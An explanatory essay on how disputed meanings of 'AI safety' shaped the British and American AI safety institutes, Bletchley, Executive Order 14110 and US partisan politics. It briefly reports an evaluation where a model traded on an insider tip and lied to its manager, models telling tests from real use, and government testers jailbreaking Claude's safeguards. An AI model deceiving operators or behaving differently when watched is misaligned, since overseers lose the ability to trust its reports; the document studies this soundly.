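# How the disputed meaning of AI safety shaped government AI safety institutes

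## What does "AI safety" mean, and what is a government safety institute?

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers used the term for years before governments took it up in 2023, but they have never agreed on which harms it covers. For some, it covers unfair or abusive treatment of people by software already in use. For others, it covers chatbots that could help someone build a weapon, or AI systems that might act against their operators' wishes and that nobody could stop. Engineers who certify aircraft and power stations have their own, older definition.

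An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models (the trained programs inside products such as chatbots) and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023. A year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

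### Four meanings and the tests they call for

The first group of concerns is fairness and social harm. A company might use a language model, an AI model that reads and writes text, to score job applications. A tester can submit the same application many times, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the scores that different groups receive. A consistent gap is bias, meaning systematic unfairness in the system's outputs. Ordinary engineering can handle such a harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lists biased text in an illustrative risk table with a severity ("critical") and a likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten), much as an engineer might list a faulty brake. Social harm also includes damage to users' mental health, such as when a chatbot flatters a person's delusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global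 AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) calls for real-world trials of such effects with a cautious, graduated release, as in medicine.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One test for biology is the uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet. The difference in their results measures what the model adds. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models whose files anyone can download need a harsher test. Casper and colleagues want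 testers to retrain these models for harm before release and see what they can then do.

Loss of control is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They also describe a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only systems that seek power, not those that are merely unpredictable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a much broader definition, which ties control to setting and achieving goals. By that definition, the potential for people to lose some control to AI has long existed, even with systems far short of superintelligence. To test for power-seeking, a tester can put a model in a closed computer environment, give it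 a long task and watch whether it works around the restrictions. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behavior during a test is weaker evidence than it once was. Such a test also wouldn't detect passive loss of control, which researchers would have to look for in offices and ministries.

Engineers assess the safety of a particular system in a particular setting. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car. A system requirement describes what the car is for, such as taking the appropriate lane before a turn. A safety requirement limits what the car may do to others in the process. For example, it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make anyone driving at a legal speed accelerate, brake or swerve at more than two meters per second squared. Engineers can check on a test track whether the car complies. Industry also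 grades the acceptable failure rate of equipment that guards against such hazards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) reproduces the scale. A protective function at the lowest level may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level may fail 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the time.

Reliability is only part of safety in this tradition. A car that always reaches the correct lane but forces other drivers to brake is reliable and still unsafe. Some engineers go further and treat safety as a property of the whole system of people, organizations and equipment, rather than of the machine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a standard accuracy score, takes this view on the grounds that individual bad decisions lead to accidents only where the system allows it. A safety test of a diagnostic model would therefore have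 to include the hospital that uses it.

Two international documents from 2026 show how much the boundaries of AI safety can shift. The 2025 edition of Bengio's report, which governments commissioned after the first AI Safety Summit, covered bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright. The February 2026 edition leaves all of them out. Five months later, Casper and colleagues published a research agenda that included child sexual abuse images and users' mental health as well as bioweapons and loss of control. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes contributed to it. Casper and Mindermann worked on both documents, so the lists probably differ more because the documents have different purposes than because they come from rival camps.

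### Safety and security

Outside AI, engineers distinguish safety, which means keeping a system from harming the world around it, from security, which means keeping hostile people from harming the system. Khlaaf makes this distinction, as do Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Qi, Huang and colleagues point out that nuclear negotiators handled the two separately, so laws and information-sharing practices developed differently for each.

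Safety and security also need different tools. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver computes it again, and a mismatch shows that noise has corrupted the transmission. A checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because they can compute a new one to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

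The distinction between safety and security also affects testing. Someone worried about accidents can sample ordinary use and estimate how often things go wrong. But Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions. A model that gives one dangerous answer per million ordinary questions might therefore pass a safety test and fail a security test.

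A model could give a user the same instructions for making a pathogen in several situations that would be classified differently. If the user means to kill people and simply asks, nobody has tampered with the model. This is a safety failure if the criterion is the direction of the harm, from the system out into the world. It is a security matter if the criterion is intent, which Lin and colleagues prefer, because a malicious person is behind it. If the model would normally refuse and the user finds wording that gets past the refusal (a "jailbreak"), the user has also breached the system itself. Qi and colleagues discuss the parallel case of bomb instructions. Critics of jailbreak research say these instructions are too naive to hurt anyone, but a security specialist can reply that the guardrail failed, and that the same failure will matter a great deal once the model can give better instructions.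 If the user is a curious student who falls ill after trying the recipe, the harm is an accident and counts as a safety failure by either criterion.

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and secure if it is "resilient to technical interference". Under these definitions, the pathogen recipe is a safety problem and theft of the model's code is a security problem. But governments often use "security" to mean protecting the country against hostile states and criminals. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), whose title includes the Chinese word for both safety and security, notes that the British government cited national security and criminal misuse when it renamed its institute in 2025. Most work on those problems would count as safety work under the glossary's definitions.

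Such mismatches have practical effects. The US National Science Foundation ran a grant program for safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries. Qi and colleagues describe how a similar gap could arise in lawmaking. Academics might call for "AI safety" rules, assuming that these include security, while officials trained to separate the two terms write rules against accidents only, without anyone noticing the gap.

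### The dispute over the definition

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the broadest answer in *What Is AI Safety?*, which defines AI safety research as research "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This definition covers bias, surveillance and lost jobs equally with rogue machines. Work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on who may legitimately wield power through AI, often falls outside it because that work is not about reducing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two rivals, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether using it would reduce harm.

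There is a good case for defining AI safety broadly when the goal is to explain why models produce harmful output. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods rarely depend on the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. A definition that includes research on bomb-making instructions but excludes research on hate speech separates two examples of the same phenomenon.

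Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker. They imagine a research community that ranks every project by how much harm it would prevent, and compare it with communities that first rule out the non-catastrophic projects or the non-engineering ones. The unrestricted community does best, because anyone who chooses well from a full list will do at least as well as someone who must choose from part of it. But this depends on people choosing well, and actual funders and agencies have fashions, patrons and limited staff. To the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority, Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on them would keep its priority wherever it deserved it, though they suspect it would not deserve priority over other work. A reader who suspects the opposite will want a firmer guarantee.

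The field is divided. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that about 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the camps. But 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers had touched on both subjects, by a loose keyword count. Roytburg and Miller trace the hostility to ethics researchers' complaint that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, and to safety researchers' complaint that calls for justice give an engineer nothing definite to build.

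Khlaaf and West object to something different, which they call "safety revisionism". In established practice, the public, through its institutions, first decides how much risk it will tolerate. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then look for the hazards of one system in one use and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system stays within the limit. An international standard defines safety in this sense as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Khlaaf and West say that AI companies use this vocabulary without following the procedure. The companies set their own limits, test general abilities ("capabilities") with no particular use in mind, and use "safety case" for arguments that support unquantified claims, such as that a model will not cause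 a large-scale catastrophe. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West make the same complaint about the British institute's evaluations.

The charge of borrowed vocabulary is convincing. Regulators and military buyers trust terms like "safety case" because of the procedure behind them, and a buyer may well assume that the procedure took place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives another example from this literature, a definition of harm that starts at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths" and so excludes bias and psychological damage before the analysis begins. The charge of *replacement* is harder to sustain. Lin and colleagues trace AI safety to worries about superintelligent machines in the 2000s, so it looks more like a second tradition with the same name than a corrupted version of engineering.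 Engineering methods are also hard to apply in practice. As Khlaaf conceded in 2023, nobody can yet calculate failure rates for these models as engineers do for control equipment, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. That is a strong reason to keep such models out of weapons and power stations, but it is less help to an official who has to say something about a chatbot that millions of people already use for all kinds of tasks.

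Lin and colleagues want separate definitions, with AI safety covering unintended harm and AI security covering deliberate attacks. This distinction works well for choosing tools, as the checksum shows, but badly for dividing up responsibilities, because misuse falls under both. Their diagram places misuse where the two fields meet. Their table of chatbot examples lists avoiding inherently harmful instructions under safety, and preventing deliberate misuse to write malicious code under security. A single refusal often does both, and neither the model nor a tester can see what the user intends. Lin and colleagues conclude by recommending that organizations manage both kinds of risk together.

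Others argue for a narrower focus. Bengio, who chairs the international report, gives two reasons in the foreword for limiting its scope to risks that arise at the frontier, meaning from the most capable models of the day. Uncertainty is greatest there, so careful analysis adds the most, and other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, can deal with the rest. The report still covers more than catastrophes, with chapters on jobs and on criminal uses such as fraud. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) goes further and reserves "loss of control" for cases that threaten catastrophe or human extinction, because these "merit different treatment and urgency". The reasoning is that a permanent loss of control can't be reversed, whereas a government can find a biased benefits system, repair it and compensate people. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind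 and whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote as a proponent, fears that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks such an outcome is, and experts still disagree widely about that. Bengio's argument from division of labor does not depend on such an estimate, only on someone else actually doing the remaining work. His argument is also the easiest of these to combine with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, because a field can cover every harm while one agency within it addresses a few.

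### What a safety institute is

Araujo and colleagues describe the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan founded in 2023 and 2024 as technical bodies inside government whose official task is limited to the safety of advanced AI and which have no regulatory powers. They mainly carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They also do research, help to write technical standards, and cooperate with companies and with each other. By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could assist cyberattacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use to do harm, whether they could carry out long sequences of actions that people might struggle to control, and whether users could prompt them to bypass their safeguards.

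An institute of this kind needs companies to cooperate voluntarily, whereas a regulator can compel them. The European Union's AI Office runs evaluations too, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of general-purpose models to document and evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. A company that refused to work with the British or American institute would have broken no such law. Araujo and colleagues think companies cooperate partly because they expect tougher rules if they don't. They see the institutes' lack of powers as an advantage on balance because it keeps them small, expert and out of some political fights. But they also note that a body that depends on companies for access may find it hard to stay impartial about them.

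A safety institute has to choose which tests to run, and that choice depends on how it defines safety. In 2024 the American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million, which was not enough to run uplift studies, hiring audits, containment tests and hazard analyses of hospitals all at once. The choice of tests then determines who gets hired, since an uplift study requires biologists and a fairness audit requires people who understand discrimination. The British and American institutes recruited heavily among specialists in advanced models. Paul Christiano, who joined the American institute, had pioneered training models on human judgments of their answers, and Geoffrey Irving, who joined the British one, had worked on having AI systems debate each other so that people can supervise them.

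How an institute defines safety also affects who criticizes it. Araujo and colleagues report that the institutes drew opposing complaints within their first year. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued that testing models in isolation reveals little about their effects in real settings and covers bias and fairness poorly. American interest groups argued that any emphasis on safety would hold the country back against China. Even people who wanted an American institute disagreed about its scope. Qi and colleagues describe a panel convened by the government's National AI Advisory Committee, where some participants worried that the definition of AI safety was expanding and others answered that the institute could not meet its safety goals without a broader one.

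## How did the first institutes define safety?

The British and American governments both defined safety broadly when they founded their institutes. The documents they published between late 2023 and mid-2024 covered discrimination, weapons and loss of control, and mostly did not set priorities among them. The tests the institutes published in 2024 were much narrower.

### From taskforce to institute in Britain

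The British institute began as a project to get the country using AI. In April 2023 ministers put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes plans to spend the money on computing infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. "Safe" appears often in the announcement, usually next to "reliable". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that safe and reliable systems would give the public and businesses enough trust in AI to adopt it.

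By September the emphasis had changed. Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in its first progress report the taskforce gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Its two examples were models that write software, which could make cyberattacks worse, and models that understand biology, which could increase biological threats. The government included danger in its definition of frontier AI, which covered models whose capabilities might "severely threaten public safety and global security" (quoted in UKTN, 2023). Three of the taskforce's first seven advisers came from the national security establishment, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The partners were more varied. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined to develop social evaluations. Heidy Khlaaf, who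 later criticized the institute's evaluations for borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering, led a partner firm's work on cybersecurity.

In UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the minister explained the taskforce's new name as an acknowledgment of its role in evaluating risk, but also expected the taskforce to deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector.

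Social harms became more prominent in October. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave bias and fairness their own heading, alongside misuse and loss of control. The Frontier AI Taskforce hired Rumman Chowdhury, who had run an AI ethics team at Twitter, to help evaluate societal impacts. It also hired Jade Leung, who had led work at OpenAI on governing very advanced AI.

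In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on October 26, Sunak (2023) announced a permanent AI Safety Institute that would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". A week later, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* repeated this description and gave humanity losing control of AI completely as an example of an extreme risk.

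This wording names only the two ends of a range of risks. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could each find their concern in it. It does not mention biological weapons and cyberattacks, which were the reason for the taskforce's new name, although Sunak had listed them earlier in the speech. It also does not specify how much of the work would go to each risk.

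The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was more exact. It describes the mission as to "minimise surprise" when AI improves faster than people expect, which doesn't specify a harm. But it also acknowledges disagreement over several key terms and offers working definitions. It defines AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms may be deliberate or accidental, may be physical, psychological, social or economic, and may affect anyone from one person to the whole world. This definition is about as broad as the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended. The paper defines AI security separately and more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers, and puts both safety and security in scope.

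DSIT then listed four early priorities for testing:

- "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those that could also help someone do harm, such as skill in chemistry, biology or hacking
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- loss of control, including the ability to deceive operators or to make copies of itself

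Bias was therefore an explicit part of the mandate, but other parts of the paper limited what the institute could do about it. The institute would cover the most capable general-purpose models, and specialized systems only if they had high potential for harm. A small vendor's biased hiring software probably fell outside this scope, even though discrimination in hiring fits the definition of a safety problem. DSIT also expected testers to study societal impacts partly after release, from usage data and incident reports, which companies mostly hold.

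The paper's case for a government institute also favored a focus on weapons and cyberattacks. DSIT argued that only governments could run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For societal impacts, it named five British organizations and programs whose existing work the institute could build on. The institute had been told to avoid duplicating work, so it had good reason to leave bias to them.

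### Three uses of "safe" at Bletchley

The British institute opened on November 2, 2023, the last day of the first AI Safety Summit, which was held at Bletchley Park. The day before, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, had agreed on a joint statement at the summit. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

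The declaration uses "safe" and "safety" in three ways. In the opening paragraph, AI should be safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", so safety covers nearly everything one might want from the technology. Two paragraphs later, safety is one item in a list that also includes human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy. The next paragraph is about "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The main concerns are cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the potential harm is described as "serious, even catastrophic".

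The countries called every issue on the long list "critically important", but for most of them they mainly welcomed work already under way in existing international bodies. For frontier risks they adopted an agenda close to the work of a safety institute, including evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more scientific capacity in government. Araujo and colleagues likewise take the frontier paragraph as the relevant definition. They argue that sector agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects in their own sectors, while the most advanced models change so quickly that they justify a dedicated body.

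### Executive Order 14110 and the American institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the summit. Its title refers to the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, and it covers far more than an institute could take on. The section on safety and security required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and how those models did in safety tests. It also required agencies to assess how AI might help someone make CBRN weapons. A section on equity and civil rights covered discrimination in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing. In another, Biden asked regulators to protect consumers, patients, passengers and students. Further sections covered workers, privacy and the government's use of AI.

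The order covered both civil rights and weapons, but mostly under different headings and through different agencies. The headings sometimes overlapped. For example, the order defined red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and listed discriminatory outputs as one such flaw. But it defined the models of greatest concern, "dual-use foundation models", by whether they might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception.

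The order directed NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of areas where harm might arise. The order did not create an institute, but the Commerce Department announced one on November 1 to carry out these tasks. *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2023) reported that the institute's purpose was to evaluate the most advanced models.

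NIST had already defined "safe" in its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The framework lists "safe" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, meaning that a system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Fairness, with harmful bias managed, is a separate characteristic, so in NIST's terms a biased system was untrustworthy but not necessarily unsafe. A name that mentioned only "safety" was therefore narrower than the framework the institute came from.

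The institute's public documents did little to settle what "safety" meant. In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to advise on the institute's work. Its working groups covered red-teaming, capability testing, labeling AI-generated content, managing the risks of generative AI, and safety and security. The strategy that followed in May rested on two premises, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its goals were to advance that science, spread good practice and support cooperation, which were broad enough that a civil rights group and a weapons specialist could both have endorsed them.

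### What the institutes tested in 2024

The British institute studied bias at first. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend careers. They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13 percent of the time and usually suggested historian instead. The researchers also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes.

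The same paper includes work on loss of control. Apollo Research, a safety organization, put a model in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then had a simulated colleague pass it an insider tip. The model bought the stock 70 percent of the time and often lied to its manager about the tip. UK AISI cautioned that this was a single example and did not show how often such behavior would occur in real use.

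By then the plan had narrowed. In November 2023 the "societal impacts" priority had explicitly included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In February 2024, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) described it as studying how interacting with AI affects people and what they use it for. Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also announced that the institute would find "other ways of collaborating" with Chowdhury, and that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, would lead the societal work. The institute planned to concentrate next on AI's psychological effects and its effects on people's beliefs, which are also social harms but different ones from discrimination.

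Later in the year the institutes published results from three larger exercises. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May, reported on five models that were already public. The other two exercises were joint British and American evaluations that each tested one model before its release. US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November 2024 and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* in December 2024.

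| Exercise | Bias | Chemistry and biology | Cyberattacks | Autonomy and AI development | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five public models, May | None | Over 600 questions | 105 challenges | Tasks taking a person from under 1 hour to 20 hours | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November | None | Biology only | 40 American and 47 British challenges | Yes | Yes |
| o1, December | None | Biology only | 40 American and 47 British challenges | Yes | None |

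The published exercises included eleven tests, counting each subject once per exercise. Three tests concerned biology or chemistry, three cyberattacks, three autonomy and two safeguards, so each of the first three subjects accounted for roughly a quarter of the total. None concerned bias. Including the February paper's three case studies, on misuse, bias and autonomy, brings bias to one in fourteen, or about 7 percent.

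This estimate is crude because the number of subjects is a poor guide to money or staff time, and much of the work was never published. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reported in November 2024 that the British institute had evaluated 16 models and had a set of tests for impacts on society, but could not release all its results. The British institute also withheld its biology findings from both joint reports, so the true share for biology may well be higher. Some requests in the safeguard tests concerned toxic content, which is a social harm of a kind. Still, it would take a lot of unpublished bias testing to change the overall picture.

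The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. On the American set of 40, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5 percent and o1 solved 45 percent. To test autonomy, the American institute asked each model to improve a machine-learning program, on a scale from no improvement (0 percent) to the best that people had managed (100 percent). Claude averaged 57 percent and o1 averaged 48. These scores are relevant to loss of control because a model that can do AI research might help build more powerful systems. But they measure only what a model can do, and the British mandate also included examining tendencies, such as deceiving operators. The reports on the three exercises include no test of whether a model was inclined to deceive anyone.

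Few of the published tests therefore covered the risks at either of the extremes Sunak had named, and most covered risks in between. Even there, the tests did not cover every CBRN risk, because none of the three exercises included a radiological or nuclear test.

The joint reports also show that the two governments did not fully share a definition of harm. US AISI and UK AISI both got past Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, but they noted that what counts as a harmful request "is often subjective" and varies between jurisdictions, including between the US and the UK.

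The American institute's other work had a similar emphasis. In July 2024 it published draft guidance for developers on managing misuse, whose concerns included biological weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. On the same day NIST published a broader guide to generative AI, which listed harmful bias among twelve risks. NIST thus continued to issue guidance on bias, but outside the institute's guidance on misuse. In August the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models before release. In October a presidential memorandum on national security required the institute to test at least two frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for autonomy.

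In November the institute set up a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. It covered areas including nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the cyber work for the o1 test, and specialists from Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with the biology.

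All this happened before either government renamed its institute. In Britain, the narrowing also began before the change of government in July 2024. By November, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, were describing a focus on "the gravest of risks which are the sober responsibility of governments".

### Was the ambiguity deliberate?

The founders of a project can win wider support by leaving its central term vague, because groups that disagree about the term can each believe the project serves their own aims. A precise term would drive some of them away. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg called this strategic ambiguity in 1984. Compromise drafting also produces broad texts, but it does so by including every item the parties insist on, so their differences remain visible.

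The Bletchley Declaration looks like a compromise, with a long list of concerns that reads as though many delegations had each added something. Its stronger commitments are in a separate passage on frontier risks. Executive Order 14110 is also broad, but it isn't especially vague, since it assigns most tasks to a named agency, often with a deadline. The British founding paper seems the least evasive of the three, because it acknowledges the dispute and then defines its terms.

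The case for strategic ambiguity is stronger when it comes to priorities. None of the founding documents ranked the harms or divided the money between them, so supporters could assume their own ranking. Among the endorsements that Hogarth collected, Sam Altman of OpenAI praised the institute's potential to measure "frontier system risks". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent skeptic about AI catastrophe, hoped it would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations". Altman and LeCun could support the same tests while expecting different results. In the government's launch announcement, Nick Clegg of Meta welcomed work on both AI's current problems and "technology that does not yet exist" in one sentence.

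Strategic ambiguity would produce this effect, but the effect doesn't show that anyone planned it. The lack of a ranking also has an innocent explanation, since DSIT wanted the institute to make the debate less speculative and more empirical, and ranking the risks before measuring them would have prejudged its findings. Internal drafts or officials' recollections might show whether the ambiguity was intended. On the published evidence, compromise and honest uncertainty seem enough to explain the wording, though the lack of a ranking probably did help to attract such varied support.

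The support attracted by the broad wording brought China and the United States into one declaration, and rival companies into voluntary testing. In Britain, it came with a commitment to keep the institute's annual funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show a continued need for the money. The broad wording also let the institutes shift effort towards cyber and biology without asking for a new mandate.

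But the broad definitions also exposed the institutes to criticism for work they had not done. Before the British institute existed, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that the government worried too much about speculative catastrophes and too little about harms already occurring. Once ministers had promised to explore bias, these critics could hold the institute to that promise. In the United States, the executive order tied model testing to civil rights policy, so opponents of either had a reason to attack the whole order. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

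The lack of a ranking also let whoever was in office choose the priorities. In February 2025, a British minister told the House of Commons that the department dealt with bias "in other places" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the 2023 definition of AI safety did not rule this out.

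## Why did "safety" become a partisan word in the United States?

American politicians argued about government AI safety work for more than a year before the word "safety" became partisan. As late as August 2024, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn was promoting a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. By March 2025, President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the institute's work, Vice President JD Vance had belittled safety concerns in front of other governments, and NIST had reportedly removed "AI safety" from an agreement with its research partners.

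### A hiring dispute and an image generator

The institute's first critics in Congress came from both parties. In December 2023 Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led a letter to NIST about the research it planned to fund. According to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they worried that AI safety researchers relied on each other's findings, faced little rigorous criticism and disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They also complained that NIST had not announced a competition for the money. One possible recipient was RAND, a research organization with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Some of the movement's largest donors give high priority to preventing AI from destroying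 humanity.

In March 2024 the same connection caused trouble inside NIST. According to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, employees threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source said officials had rushed the hiring. The story relies on at least two anonymous sources and does not identify anyone who made the threat, so it is unclear how many people objected.

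Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that the executive order directed NIST to work on CBRN risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". But Kaushik also sympathized with the scientists. NIST's reputation came from methodical measurement, and its leaders now wanted it to evaluate risks that were still hypothetical. The Commerce Department went ahead in April. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion* cited Christiano's technical work at OpenAI and a project he had started to have outsiders evaluate frontier models.

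Unlike any of this, the Gemini episode divided Republicans from Democrats, although it had nothing to do with the institute. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of historical figures, and the results included Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

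Google's engineers had tried to correct bias in the sense of systematic unfairness, while conservatives saw political bias in the result. The American institute was three months old and had set no rules that Google could have been following. But anyone who wanted to argue that "responsible AI" meant forcing progressive politics on users could now use the pictures as evidence.

### The platform and the two bills of 2024

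In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Executive Order 14110, which it said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI and hinders innovation, as MeriTalk reported. In its place, the party supported AI development based on free speech and human flourishing. The passage on AI didn't mention safety or the institute.

At the end of that month, the Senate Commerce Committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a basis in law. Its sponsors included the committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, and the Republicans Todd Young, Roger Wicker and Blackburn. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the entire text, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). Cruz told the committee that the bill would write a "radical AI Safety Institute" into law.

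The committee approved the bill anyway, by a voice vote, along with several of Cruz's amendments. Transformer reported that one would have the president prohibit federal guidance saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should carry out equity assessments. That amendment was aimed at fairness policy across the government, and the institute kept its name and its testing work. A week later, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presented the bill as a way to maintain American leadership and referred to the Safety Institute by name.

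In the House, Republicans and Democrats wrote a similar bill with a different name. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Lucas and Lofgren on September 9, 2024 (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 9497*, 2024). Obernolte and Lieu chaired the House's AI task force (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*). The bill would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" (House Science Committee Democrats, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, 2024).

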